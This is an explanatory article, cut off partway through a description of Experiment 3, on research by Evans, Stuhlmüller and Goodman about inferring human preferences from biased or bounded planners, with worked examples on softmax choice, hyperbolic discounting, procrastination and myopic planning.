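# Learning the Preferences of Bounded Agents (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015)

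## Inferring preferences from behaviour, and the assumption of random error

*Learning the Preferences of Bounded Agents* is a short paper about programs that infer what people want from what they do. Owain Evans of the University of Oxford and Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman of Stanford University wrote it and presented it in December 2015 at a workshop of NIPS, the large annual machine-learning conference. According to Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Owain Evans*, they showed that programs that assume people plan optimally draw mistaken conclusions in simple everyday situations, that these mistakes can become arbitrarily bad, and that one concise model can cover several kinds of imperfect planning and still be used to infer preferences.

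*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016), a companion paper for the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, sets out the formal method that both papers use.

### From choices to utilities

One way to learn what a social network's users enjoy is to infer it from what they clicked on. Asking them is only a partial substitute. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman point out in the slides for their AAAI talk that people act on preferences they cannot report in numbers, for instance when they drive a car or plan a holiday in detail.

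Such a program is meant to infer a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how much the agent (the person or machine that chooses) values it. When outcomes are uncertain, a rational agent takes the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the possible utilities weighted by their probabilities. In their online textbook *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues give the example of Tom, who is choosing between two restaurants. A bad meal is worth −10 to him, a good one 6 and a spectacular one 8. The Italian restaurant serves these with probabilities of 20, 60 and 20 per cent, so its expected utility is 3.2. For the French restaurant, the probabilities are 5, 90 and 5 per cent and the expected utility is 5.3, so Tom should choose that one.

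Most decisions come in sequences, in which early steps determine what is possible later. The usual formal model is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a utility for each action in each state, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state based only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for what to do in every state the agent might reach.

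Planning derives a policy from utilities. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) does the reverse, inferring an agent's utility or reward function from its observed actions. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, posed the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The main difficulty they identified, which they called degeneracy, is that many reward functions make the same policy optimal. In the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. They addressed this with heuristics that favour reward functions under which the observed policy does much better than the alternatives.

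Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, approached the same problem from psychology. They wanted to explain how people read one another's goals, and they proposed that an observer assumes roughly rational planning and then runs that assumption in reverse. Their test cases were animated figures moving through simple mazes, where every step has a small cost until the figure reaches its goal. For each goal the figure might have, the model computes how probable the observed path would be, and combines this with a prior, the probability of that goal before any movement:

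P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) · P(goal)

In Bayesian inverse planning, a detour that would be wasteful on the way to one corner but efficient on the way to another raises the probability that the agent is heading for the second. Baker and colleagues put a prior on goals, whereas Evans and his co-authors put one on whole utility functions. The method does not remove degeneracy, but it represents the uncertainty more accurately than a rule that picks a single utility function, because utility functions that fit the behaviour equally well keep their share of the probability.

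### The softmax rule

Bayes' rule needs a probability for every action, including the poor ones. If the model agent always took the best action, a single slip would have probability zero under the person's true utility function, and the observer would discard the truth for good. The common solution is softmax choice, in which the chance of an action rises exponentially with its expected utility. The AAAI paper has it in this form:

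C(a; s) ∝ exp(α · EU_s[a])

Here C(a; s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, and EU_s[a] is the expected utility of that action. The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", and dividing each score by the total over all available actions gives the probabilities. The noise parameter α sets how reliably the agent picks the better option. At α = 0 the choice is random, and as α grows without limit the agent becomes a perfect maximiser. Tom's expected utilities for the restaurants differ by 2.1, so with α = 1 the odds that he eats French are exp(2.1), or about 8 to 1, which is roughly 89 per cent of the time.

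For sequences of choices, expected utility has to include what comes afterwards:

EU_s[a] = U(s, a) + E( EU_s′[a′] )

U(s, a) is the utility the agent gets immediately from taking action a in state s. The next state, s′, comes from the transition function T(s, a), the next action, a′, comes from the agent's own choice rule C(s′), and E is the average over both. The formula is recursive because the value of each step includes the value of the next one, until the problem ends. Since a′ comes from C, every plan includes a forecast of the agent's later choices. This forecast is correct for an optimal agent but may be wrong for a time-inconsistent one.

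Softmax has several advantages. The textbook describes it as simple and mathematically tractable, and notes that psychologists have tested it on human choices. Errors also become less likely as the stakes rise. In one of the textbook's examples, a hiker above a steep hill may take an inefficient route when little depends on it but will rarely fall down the slope. The rule is still in use. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) describes IRL as assuming an approximately optimal human, and in one of its two models people converge on the softmax rule, also called Boltzmann rationality, as they learn.

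### The smoker who wants to quit

Softmax describes random error, but many human errors are systematic. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit and regrets smoking. In the textbook, he is called Fred. He has tried to quit several times, knows the health effects, and has learned from experience what the cravings are like, so lack of information does not explain his smoking.

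Suppose that Fred smokes on nine days out of ten, and that an observer treats each day as a separate one-step choice with α = 1. Under softmax, the ratio of the two probabilities equals the exponential of the difference in utility. The ratio is 0.9/0.1 = 9, so

U(smoke) − U(abstain) = ln 9 ≈ 2.2

The observer concludes that Fred values smoking above abstaining by 2.2, and attributes the tenth day to noise. Fred himself says that he prefers abstaining and that smoking is the error.

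Watching Fred for longer does not help. If he smokes on 900 days out of 1,000, the estimate is still 2.2, only more certain. Assuming that he chooses more randomly makes the estimate worse, raising it to 22 when α = 0.1. For any α above zero, softmax makes the better of two actions more probable, so we would infer that a person prefers whatever he does most of the time. Random error can explain an occasional lapse, but not a mistake that Fred makes nearly every day.

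This observer would still predict Fred's behaviour very well, so the fault is easy to miss. Evans and colleagues stress that a model can predict well and yet fail to identify what the person values. This matters once a program acts on its conclusions. For example, a shopping assistant built on this inference would keep Fred supplied with cigarettes.

One defence of the standard model is that a craving makes Fred briefly believe that smoking is worth it, so he acts rationally on a false belief. The textbook's objection is that a rational agent changes its beliefs in response to evidence, whereas a craving changes what Fred wants without giving him evidence about the world. A second defence is that Fred really does prefer to smoke and that his talk of quitting counts for little. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman do not rule this out in advance. In their AAAI slides, they propose inferring biases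 "(or lack thereof)" jointly with preferences, which keeps a consistent preference for smoking as one hypothesis among several.

### Hyperbolic discounting

To represent the other hypothesis, the observer needs a model of someone who predictably does what he would rather not do. The authors take one from psychology and economics. Hyperbolic discounting weights a reward at delay d by 1/(1+kd), where the constant k sets how steeply the agent discounts the future. The AAAI paper illustrates it with k = 1, days as the unit and a choice between two sums of money:

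| Choice | Smaller, sooner | Larger, later | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 now or $110 tomorrow | 100/1 = 100 | 110/2 = 55 | $100 |
| $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 days | 100/31 ≈ 3.23 | 110/32 ≈ 3.44 | $110 |

After 30 days, the second choice becomes the first. The agent who planned to hold out for $110 then takes the $100, although the offer has not changed. This happens because moving a reward from today to tomorrow halves its weight, while moving it from day 30 to day 31 reduces it by about 3 per cent. Exponential discounting, the standard assumption in economics and reinforcement learning, multiplies the weight by the same factor for each day of delay, so an exponential discounter who prefers the $110 in advance still prefers it when the day comes.

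The same calculation can be done for Fred, using illustrative figures. Suppose a cigarette gives him 10 units of pleasure when he smokes it and 15.6 units of harm a day later, in coughing and regret. Without discounting, abstaining is better by 5.6. But when he is deciding whether to smoke now, he gives the next day's harm half weight, so smoking comes out ahead by 10 − 7.8 = 2.2. With α = 1, he smokes on nine days out of ten, as before. When he considers the same cigarette a day in advance, he values the pleasure at 5 and the harm at 5.2, so he resolves not to smoke the next day.

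Smoking on nine days in ten is therefore equally consistent with a man who prefers smoking by 2.2 and a man who prefers abstaining by 5.6. Other behaviour can distinguish the two. The textbook mentions smokers who use patches and throw their cigarettes away, and a man who simply liked smoking would have no reason to do either.

### Naive and Sophisticated agents

Hyperbolic discounting describes how an agent values delayed rewards, but not whether the agent knows that it discounts this way. A Naive agent wrongly expects its later selves to follow its current plan, while a Sophisticated agent correctly predicts what they will choose. Evans and his co-authors credit the formal definitions to the economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin.

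In the AAAI paper both agents use the same recursion, now with the delay d included:

C(a; s, d) ∝ exp(α · EU_s,d[a])

EU_s,d[a] = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E( EU_s′,d+1[a′] )

Each step into the imagined future raises d by one, so later utilities count for less. The agents differ only in where the imagined next action a′ comes from:

- Naive: a′ comes from C(s′, d+1).
- Sophisticated: a′ comes from C(s′, 0).

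The Naive agent predicts its next choice by evaluating rewards at their delay from today, whereas the Sophisticated agent sets the delay d to 0 at the time of that choice and so anticipates how strongly it will be tempted. Both agents act with d = 0, so only the Sophisticated agent predicts its choice correctly.

Suppose an agent choosing between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31 days can pay a small fee today to make the later payment binding. A Naive agent will pay nothing, because it expects to wait for the $110 anyway. A Sophisticated agent foresees that it will take the $100 when day 30 arrives. It now values the $110 at $3.44 and the $100 at $3.23, so it will pay up to about 21 cents to commit itself. But it still has the bias, and if it has no way to commit and cannot avoid the temptation, it also chooses inconsistently.

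This distinction lets an observer learn from more kinds of behaviour. For example, a time-consistent agent would seem to have no reason to pay to remove one of its own options. If a Sophisticated agent does so, the observer can infer both what it wants and what it expects it would do if the option remained.

### Biases, bounds and the origin of the project

Time inconsistency is one of many kinds of systematic error. *Human Preferences and Human Control for Reinforcement Learners* (Evans, 2017) divides these errors into cognitive biases, such as hyperbolic discounting and the distorted treatment of risk described in prospect theory, and cognitive bounds, such as forgetting and planning only a few steps ahead.

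The textbook distinguishes bounds from biases by which agents would make the error. Bounds come from limited time and memory, which affect any agent. The number of possible sequences of actions and observations grows very quickly with the size of a problem, so every realistic planner, human or machine, faces some problems it cannot solve exactly. A visitor who walks around a large city and later forgets where most of the restaurants were is limited by memory. Biases are errors on problems that a simple program could easily solve, such as sticking to a plan to wait one more day for ten dollars. The textbook treats the distinction as loose, since many psychologists regard biases as by-products of shortcuts that people use to cope with their bounds. The distinction matters little for inferring preferences, because an observer who treats either kind of error as random noise can misread what the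 person prefers.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman presented *Learning the Preferences of Bounded Agents* on 11 December 2015 at a Montreal workshop on bounded optimality, which Goodman organised with three others. The workshop announcement, *Bounded Optimality and Rational Metareasoning* by Gershman, Lieder and colleagues, starts from the standard account of rationality, which describes how an agent should reason with limited information. Bounded optimality adds limits on time and computing power, and concerns the best that an agent can do within them. Metareasoning is the further problem of how to allocate scarce computation. The organisers wanted to bring computer scientists who design such agents together with psychologists and neuroscientists who study the brain as an example of one. Evans and his co-authors addressed a different question, which was how an observer can tell what someone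 wants when that person plans under such limits.

The money came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced technology. It recommended $227,212 for a project led by Evans, "Inferring Human Values: Learning 'Ought', not 'Is'". According to the project summary in the institute's *Inferring Human Values*, existing algorithms assume that people always plan and act optimally, although people are often worse than Google Maps even at planning routes. Evans proposed to develop algorithms without that assumption, test them on real-world data, and compare their conclusions with people's own judgements about their preferences. He also planned to investigate the theoretical question of whether an AI could learn all of human values in this way.

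## The 2015 workshop paper: short-sighted planners and procrastination

The AAAI paper concentrates on false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting. The workshop paper adds other kinds of imperfect planning to the same framework. Kumar lists agents that plan by Monte Carlo simulation, two kinds of "greedy" or "myopic" agent, and a new scenario in which time-inconsistent agents procrastinate. Psychologists and neuroscientists had already used such limits in models of human thinking.

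A Monte Carlo planner samples a few random futures and averages over them, instead of weighing every possible outcome by its probability. Evans and colleagues define the two short-sighted planners as follows. A Myopic agent ignores all rewards and costs after some time k₁, even though it will still receive them. A bounded value-of-information agent counts later rewards but ignores the value of what it would learn after some time k₂. The textbook calls the first Reward-myopic and the second Update-myopic.

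Each of these shortcuts saves work. For example, there are 1,024 ways to choose between two restaurants over ten evenings, but someone who plans one evening at a time compares only two options each evening.

### One program for all the agents

In his 2017 slides, Evans fits the whole agent into about twenty lines of WebPPL, a programming language for probabilistic models. The program consists of two functions that call each other. The first, `agent`, scores every available action by α times its expected utility and turns the scores into softmax probabilities. The second, `expUtility`, calculates the expected utility. It takes the discounted utility of the action itself and, if any time remains, simulates the next state, calls `agent` to predict the next action, and then calls itself to value that action. This is the earlier recursion for hyperbolic discounters, with the time left, t, added:

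EU(s, a, d, t) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E( EU(s′, a′, d+1, t−1) )

The program's three arguments, `state`, `delay` and `timeLeft`, appear here as s, d and t. When t is 1, the second term drops out and the planning stops. The simpler program in the AAAI paper has no `timeLeft` and stops only at a final state. It also uses a fixed function for the average E, while the 2017 program allows different methods of estimating it through `INFER_EU`.

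Each limitation changes a different part:

| Limitation | Part of the program | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic discounting | `delay` | Later utilities count for less; the forecast of the next choice uses d+1 for a Naive agent and 0 for a Sophisticated one |
| Myopic planning | `timeLeft` | The count starts at the agent's bound, even if more time remains |
| Monte Carlo planning | `INFER_EU` | The average covers a few random samples instead of all outcomes |
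| Bounded value of information | The belief that accompanies `state` | Imagined learning stops once `delay` passes the bound |

The program on the slide assumes that the agent knows the state of the world, so the last row needs an addition to it. In the AAAI model, an uncertain agent has a probability for each possible state and updates these probabilities after every observation, including the observations it only imagines while planning. A bounded value-of-information agent skips the imagined updates beyond its bound but still learns normally from its actual observations.

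The bounds also reset at every real step. A diner with a bound of one visit plans one visit today and plans another tomorrow, but never considers the two together.

The program makes it easy to check the paper's claim that one concise model covers all these limitations. Most of them are set by a number, such as the discount constant k, the planning bound or the number of samples. An observer can put a prior on these numbers as well as on the utility function and apply Bayes' rule as before. Optimal planning is the setting with no discounting, a bound at least as long as the problem and an exact average, so an observer who allows for limitations can still conclude that the agent has none. A person may also have more than one limitation, such as being both Myopic and Naive. Allowing for limitations gives the observer more hypotheses to consider. Ten utility functions, five discount constants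 and six planning bounds already make 300 possible agents, and the observer has to work out a plan for each.

### A diner who never tries the other restaurant

A small example, with figures chosen here for illustration, shows how short-sighted planning affects what an observer infers. A diner has *N* visits left and two restaurants to choose from. Restaurant A is familiar and worth *a* per visit. Restaurant B is new. With probability *p* it is excellent and worth *G* per visit, where *G* is more than *a*, and otherwise it is worth 0. One meal there is enough to find out which.

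An optimal planner who tries B first will stay there if it is good and go back to A if it is not. The expected total is

pGN + (1 − p)(N − 1)a

Going to A every time gives Na. Trying B is therefore better when

a < pGN / (pN + 1 − p)

A Myopic agent that plans a single visit compares a with pG, the expected value of one meal at B. It does not consider that a good first meal would lead to others.

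Let p be 0.01, G be 30 and N be 10. The optimal planner tries B if A is worth less than 2.75 per visit, and the Myopic agent tries B only if A is worth less than 0.3. If A is worth 0.31 to a Myopic diner, he will go to A all ten times. An observer who knows p and G and assumes optimal planning will conclude that A is worth more than 2.75 to him, which is about nine times the true value.

The gap can become as large as one likes. If G rises and p falls so that pG stays at 0.3, the Myopic agent behaves exactly as before, but a chance of finding something wonderful and enjoying it for years is worth more and more to an optimal planner:

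| p | G | N | Myopic agent tries B if a is below | Optimal agent tries B if a is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 30 | 10 | 0.3 | 2.75 |
| 0.01 | 30 | 100 | 0.3 | 15.1 |
| 0.001 | 300 | 1,000 | 0.3 | 150 |

This is one way to understand the claim in Evans's slides that IRL on biased agents can lead to "arbitrarily mistaken inferences". The claim is about particular decision problems that he describes as simple and uncontrived, including bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options whose payoffs it may not know. Some choices do not mislead the observer. With one visit left, the diner cannot use what he learns, so both planners try B below the same value of 0.3. They also agree whenever the diner chooses between two restaurants he already knows, so an observer with enough such choices could measure a correctly without knowing how far ahead the diner plans.

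Evans adds on the same slide that a modified form of IRL can recover the true preferences. Seeing the diner go to A ten times is not enough to recover them. Suppose that two observers initially consider every value of a between 0 and 5 equally likely. The first assumes optimal planning, and her average estimate after watching the diner is 3.9. The second gives even odds to optimal and one-visit planning. She ends up about two-thirds confident that he is Myopic, and her average estimate is 3.0. Both estimates are far from 0.31. The second observer avoids wrongly ruling out values between 0.3 and 2.75, but she needs to see other choices to find out which value is right.

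The example also assumes that she knows how likely the diner thinks it is that B is good. If she doesn't, pessimism about B could also explain his behaviour, as the textbook notes in its own version of the problem. In that version, an observer who assumes the agent is optimal infers a higher value for the familiar option the more choices the agent has left, while one who allows for myopia attributes part of the behaviour to a short planning horizon.

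### Planning ahead without expecting to learn

A bounded value-of-information agent can make the same mistake as the Myopic diner even if it plans all ten visits. In the extreme case, the agent ignores everything it would learn, including from the first meal, so it imagines knowing no more about B after eating there than before. Each imagined visit to B is worth pG, so ten visits to B are worth 3 and ten visits to A are worth 10a. The agent tries B only if a is below 0.3, and an observer who assumes optimal planning overestimates A by as much as with the Myopic diner.

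A milder version, which considers what it would learn from the first meal but not from later ones, would choose optimally here because one meal is enough to judge the restaurant. It would choose poorly if the restaurant's quality became clear only on the second visit. The definition in Evans and colleagues' slides has the bound k₂ greater than zero, so it includes the milder version.

The two short-sighted agents behave differently when a guaranteed later reward requires a payment now. Suppose restaurant A sells a card for 1 that gives the diner a free meal worth 5 on his third visit. The one-visit planner considers only the price and refuses. The bounded value-of-information agent buys the card, because it counts later rewards in full and the card's value doesn't depend on learning anything. So if someone saves, invests and buys season tickets but never tries anything new, an observer has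 reason to suspect a limit on how far ahead that person anticipates learning, rather than on foresight in general.

The workshop paper has a figure for each of these agents. Both figures plot the inferred utility of restaurant A against the number of trials on which the agent chooses it, up to five trials for myopic planning and three for bounded value of information. In each, Evans and colleagues compare an observer who assumes an optimal agent with one who allows for the agent's limitation. The vertical axes are marked from 3 to 5 in the first figure and from 0.9 to 1.8 in the second, so the plots cover modest differences in utility. The large errors, like those in the table above, come from changing the problem. The diners are also simulated, so the figures can show what follows if people plan in this way, but testing whether they do would take experiments with people.

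### The hiker who does not imagine the fall

Evans and colleagues illustrate Monte Carlo planning with a hiker called John, who must choose between a tall peak and a short one. The tall peak is more spectacular but has a small probability of disaster, such as death or injury. John knows this probability and how much he values each peak. His only limitation is that he estimates the value of an action by sampling its outcomes a certain number of times.

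Suppose, for illustration, that the probability of disaster is 1 per cent, a disaster has a value of −10,000 and the short peak has a value of 100. If John imagines ten trips up the tall peak, there is about a 90 per cent chance (0.99¹⁰) that all ten go well, in which case he climbs it even if he likes it only slightly better than the short one. An exact planner would subtract an expected loss of 100 and climb the tall peak only if the view were worth more than 202. An observer who assumes exact planning and sees John set off for the tall peak will conclude that he values it more than twice as much as the short one.

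If the loss from a disaster is a million instead, the observer's minimum rises to about 10,200. John's behaviour stays the same, because the size of a disaster doesn't affect his choice if he hasn't imagined one. Softmax errors, by contrast, become rarer as the stakes rise. In the remaining 10 per cent of cases, John imagines at least one disaster, treats the risk as 10 per cent or more, and avoids a peak that might have been worth it. His estimates are right on average, but most are too optimistic and a few are far too pessimistic.

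In the paper's simulation, one observer assumes that John plans exactly, while the other has a broad prior on the number of samples he uses, including numbers large enough to make his planning indistinguishable from optimal. Both start out thinking it unlikely that the tall peak is nearly as good as disaster is bad. Both then see John go directly to the tall peak, and the authors plot their average estimates of its value for risks between 0.001 and 0.1. The prior on the peak's value matters because an observer who found such a high value plausible would not need a second explanation for John's choice.

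The second observer has an advantage that a real observer might lack, because her hypotheses include the limitation that John actually has. The same is true of the paper's other comparisons. Suppose she had allowed for hyperbolic discounting but not for sampling. The view and the fall come at about the same time, so discounting shrinks both by about the same factor and does little to explain why John takes the risk. She would still overestimate how much he values the view. Her model would be misspecified, meaning that it leaves out how the agent really chooses. A model that includes several biases can still be misspecified if it lacks the right one.

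### Promising to help a friend

The procrastination scenario again involves hyperbolic discounting. A friend will submit a paper in T days, and you can promise to send prompt comments. If you don't promise, you lose nothing. Once you have promised, you lose a tiny amount of utility, ε, each day you put off the work. Doing the work lowers your utility by 1, but you then receive R for each remaining day, since early comments help more.

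A time-consistent agent without noise either makes the promise and does the work the next day, or never promises. It promises if R(T − 2) is greater than 1 + ε. (The paper's footnote has a minus sign on the right-hand side, apparently a slip.) With T = 8, a benefit of just over 0.17 a day is enough for it to promise. The Naive agent may also make the promise, expecting to do the work the next day, and then put it off indefinitely.

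Evans and colleagues set T to 8 and show their observers an agent that promises at once and then does nothing for the remaining seven days. An observer that assumes optimal planning and one that allows for Naive discounting both infer that R is low. The observer that allows for Naive discounting infers a higher value, because steep discounting can explain part of the failure to help. The observer that assumes optimal planning also has to infer that the agent is very noisy. Promising lowers the agent's utility, so without noise an optimal agent would promise only if it were going to do the work.

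A simpler version, again with illustrative figures, makes it possible to follow the agent's reasoning day by day. The agent has already promised and cannot withdraw. The work costs 1, each day of waiting costs 0.1, and a single reward of 2 arrives the day after the work. With k = 1, the agent values its plans as follows:

| Plan | Calculation | Value today |
|---|---|---|
| Work now | −1 + 2/2 | 0 |
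| Work tomorrow | −0.1 − 1/2 + 2/3 | 0.067 |
| Work in two days | −0.1 − 0.1/2 − 1/3 + 2/4 | 0.017 |
| Work in three days | −0.1 − 0.1/2 − 0.1/3 − 1/4 + 2/5 | −0.033 |

The Naive agent prefers to work tomorrow, so it waits. The next day the values are the same and it waits again. It works only on the last possible day, because waiting then would lose 0.1 in utility and bring no reward. If it started with 30 days, it has lost 2.9 by waiting for a net gain of 1 that it could have had on the first day.

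The Sophisticated agent reasons backwards from the deadline. It knows that it will work on the last day. On the day before, it prefers to wait, which is worth 0.067. Two days before the last, waiting means a two-day delay, which is still worth 0.017. Three days before, waiting would mean a three-day delay, worth −0.033, so it works immediately. The same pattern repeats every three days back to the start, so the Sophisticated agent never delays by more than two days, although it discounts as steeply as the Naive agent.

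An observer who assumes no discounting sees the agent wait with 30 days left. Working now would give R − 1, and never working would give −0.1 a day, or −3 in total. Working later would give 0.1 less for each day of delay than working now, so waiting makes sense only if never working is the best option. That requires R − 1 to be less than −3, which means that R is below −2. The observer therefore concludes that the agent wants to avoid the result of its own work, when the true value of R is 2. With 300 days left, R would have to be below −29, so this error also has no upper limit.

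When the agent does the work on the last day, the observer has to conclude that R is above 0.9. No single reward fits both observations, so the observer can only attribute the mismatch to noise, as in the paper's simulation.

The observer of Fred, the smoker, misjudged what he wanted but predicted his behaviour well. With procrastination, an observer who assumes optimality gets both wrong. In the textbook's version, which has a ten-day deadline, two observers see the agent wait until two days are left. The one who assumes optimality puts the chance of last-minute work at 0.005, and the one who allows for discounting puts it at about 0.2. The second figure is still fairly low because that observer considers it possible that the agent does not care about the task, or discounts so steeply that it will not do the work even on the last day.

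## The companion AAAI 2016 paper: false beliefs, temptation and human judges

For the AAAI paper, Evans and colleagues gave the observer's task to both people and a program and compared their conclusions. This is the main difference from the workshop paper, which extends the same framework to other limitations but uses only simulated observers.

Evans's 2015 MIT doctoral thesis, *Bayesian computational models for inferring preferences*, also combines false beliefs with time inconsistency, as the AAAI paper does. One chapter covers agents with both problems and represents these agents as short programs. The thesis also distinguishes a person's actual preferences from informed ones, which matters whenever someone acts on a mistake.

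### What the observer has to infer

In the AAAI paper, five components define an agent:

θ = (p(s), U, Y, k, α)

Here p(s) is the agent's initial belief about the state of the world. U is its utility function. Y is its type: it either does not discount at all, or discounts as a Naive or a Sophisticated agent. The constants k and α set the strength of the discounting and the amount of softmax noise. The observer sees a sequence of actions, a₀ to a_T, and applies Bayes' rule to all five components at once:

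P(θ | actions) ∝ P(actions | θ) · P(θ)

The observer calculates the probability that someone prefers one restaurant to another by adding up the probabilities of all possible agents whose utility function ranks the restaurants in that order, whatever their beliefs, type, discounting and noise.

Evans and colleagues use independent uniform priors on bounded intervals. Independence means that the observer initially assumes no connection between, for example, liking noodles and believing that the noodle shop is open. Uniform priors still depend on the chosen interval. If α can lie anywhere between 0 and 5, the observer starts with a 20 per cent probability that it is below 1, where choices are noisy. Extending the interval to 10 halves that probability.

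The program, written in WebPPL, divides each continuous quantity into a grid of values and calculates the probability of every combination. It reuses the results for parts of the problem that recur. The answer is exact for the grid, but the grid only approximates the continuous quantities. Because the program works through every combination, the method suits small problems like the ones in the paper.

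### Planning with a false belief

If p(o|s) is the probability of observation o when the state is s, an uncertain agent's belief after observing o is

p(s|o) ∝ p(s) · p(o|s)

The agent then values each action by averaging over the states it still considers possible:

EU[a] = E_s∼p(s|o) ( U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E( EU′[a′] ) )

EU′ is the expected utility of the next action, which the agent calculates with its revised belief, the next observation it imagines and a delay of d+1. The formula adds an average over states to the earlier recursion. The agent may therefore plan well and revise its beliefs correctly but still act wastefully because its initial belief was wrong.

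For example, suppose an agent values noodles at 10 and a meal at a vegetarian cafe at 6, and the extra walking to pass the noodle shop reduces its utility by 1. If the shop turns out to be closed, the agent can go on to the cafe. Noodles are worth 4 more than the cafe meal, so the detour is worthwhile if the agent thinks the shop is more than 25 per cent likely to be open. An agent that puts this probability at 90 per cent will take the detour, and one that puts it at 10 per cent will not. If the shop is closed, both eat at the cafe, although both prefer noodles.

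### Alice, Beth and the donut shop

The paper's scenarios take place on a small map, where an agent walks from square to square to find somewhere to eat. The map has a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut chain, D1 and D2. D1 is slightly closer to the starting point. Alice, a Naive agent, takes the shortest route to the cafe, which passes D2, but turns off there and eats a donut. Beth is a Sophisticated agent with similar preferences. She takes a longer route that avoids D2, and reaches the cafe.

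Each meal has an immediate utility, on arrival, and a delayed one a step later, so the model can represent food that is tempting but not good for the agent overall. The following figures are illustrative. A donut gives 10 at once and −6 a step later, a total of 4. The cafe gives 2 and then 7, a total of 9. With k = 1 and no cost for walking, the agent values its options as follows:

| Option | Steps away | Calculation | Value |
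|---|---|---|---|
| At the start: D1 | 6 | 10/7 − 6/8 | 0.68 |
| At the start: D2 | 7 | 10/8 − 6/9 | 0.58 |
| At the start: cafe, short route | 9 | 2/10 + 7/11 | 0.84 |
| At the start: cafe, long route | 11 | 2/12 + 7/13 | 0.71 |
| Next to D2: D2 | 1 | 10/2 − 6/3 | 3.0 |
| Next to D2: cafe | 3 | 2/4 + 7/5 | 1.9 |

Alice sets off for the cafe by the short route because it has the highest value at the start. Six steps later she is next to D2, and the donut there is now worth more to her than the cafe. Beth foresees that the short route would end at D2 for her, which makes it worth 0.58, so she chooses the long route, which is worth 0.71. If the long route took one more step, its value would fall to 0.65 and she would go straight to D1.

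An observer who assumes optimal planning cannot explain Alice's path. If she wanted a donut, D1 was closer, and if she wanted to eat at the cafe, she had no reason to stop at D2. Evans and colleagues find that their model explains the path by either very high noise or Naive discounting. If she is a Naive discounter, the cafe must be worth more to her than the donut, or she would not have set out for it, but not so much more that she would have walked past D2. If we keep the figures above and change only the cafe's delayed utility, the cafe's total utility must be between about 7.3 and 14.5.

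Beth's path limits the possible values in a similar way. The paper's plot for her shows that the cafe's utility and the discount constant k must balance. If she valued the cafe too little, she would go directly to a donut shop. If she valued it very highly compared with k, she could safely take the short route. Her detour is therefore evidence about both what she likes and how tempted she expects to be.

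### A third explanation for the detour

So far the observer has known that the agent is well informed. In the next example, the noodle shop is closed and Beth may not know this. Her path now has three possible explanations: she may be avoiding temptation, her choices may be very noisy, or she may have wanted noodles, found the shop closed and gone on to the cafe.

The third explanation combines a preference with a belief. Evans and colleagues show that if the agent strongly believes the shop is open, the path is most plausible when she also values noodles highly. If she believes it is closed, the path is equally plausible however much she likes noodles, so it provides no evidence about her taste for them.

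These explanations lead to different predictions and to different ways of helping her. A program that attributes the detour to temptation might suggest routes without donut shops, while one that attributes it to a false belief would tell her the noodle shop's opening hours. Seeing her walk again after she has learned that the shop is closed would help to decide between the explanations, because a false belief about its hours could not explain a second detour.

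### How people explained the same paths

The authors argue that people make this kind of inference all the time, and they ran three experiments to test whether people's explanations resemble the model's. According to Kumar, the Stanford psychologist Daniel Hawthorne helped them recruit hundreds of people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks.

In Experiment 1, 120 people saw Alice's path or Beth's. They knew that the agent was well informed, and had already seen two episodes that suggested the agent preferred the cafe. They rated four explanations from 1 to 3. For Alice, the explanations were temptation, a wish for variety, a preference for donuts, and the cafe being too far away. For Beth, they were avoiding temptation, a wish for variety, enjoying the walk, and wanting to try the noodle shop. On average, people rated temptation highest for Alice and avoiding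 temptation highest for Beth.

This is good evidence that people find such explanations natural, including the less obvious one that someone would walk further to avoid a donut. The four options were also among the explanations people most often wrote unprompted in a pilot study. But the experiment provides little evidence about how people infer preferences, because the earlier episodes had already suggested what the agent preferred.

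In Experiment 2, the subjects saw no earlier episodes and did not know whether the agent was well informed. In Alice's case the two donut shops could differ in quality, and in Beth's the noodle shop was closed. Thirty-one people wrote explanations of Alice's path, and 40 wrote explanations of Beth's. The researchers sorted the explanations into temptation, false belief, preference and other. One subject thought that Alice did not know there was a closer donut shop, and another suggested that she might like the second shop better.

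To compare the model with these answers, the authors translated each explanation into a condition on θ. For instance, "falsely believes the noodle shop is open" became the condition that the agent assigns a probability above 0.85 to the shop being open. They then calculated the average probability of the observed path across all agents that met each condition. In both people's answers and the model's results, explanations based on false beliefs and preferences ranked above those based on temptation.

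The model ranks temptation lower because temptation explains the path only if several quantities have the right values. In the illustration above, Alice gives in at D2 only if the cafe's total utility is between 7.3 and 14.5. An observer who considers every total from 0 to 40 equally likely would expect only 18 per cent of Naive agents with these discount and donut values to take her path. A strong liking for the donuts at D2 explains her path over a much wider range of values. People may have ranked the explanations in this order for the same reason, or because not knowing about a shop is a common experience.

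Evans and colleagues report that people and the model agree on the three highest-scoring explanations. This agreement is weaker than it sounds, because with four categories it means only that they agree on which one scored lowest. The groups were also small. For a category that about half of the subjects chose, the 95 per cent margin of error would be about ±18 percentage points with 31 people and ±15 with 40, so the exact order of people's explanations is uncertain. The contrast with Experiment 1 is more informative. Temptation did best when the subjects had reason to rule out ignorance and a preference for donuts, and fell behind when they did not, as one would expect if people weigh explanations against each other.

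### Donuts twice, the cafe once

Experiment 3 is the closest of the three to the problem of Fred, the smoker, because it tested whether observers can infer that someone prefers the option they choose less often. Fifty people saw the same agent in three episodes. It ate donuts in the first and third, and took Beth's long route to the cafe in the second. The subjects then judged whether it preferred the donuts or the cafe.

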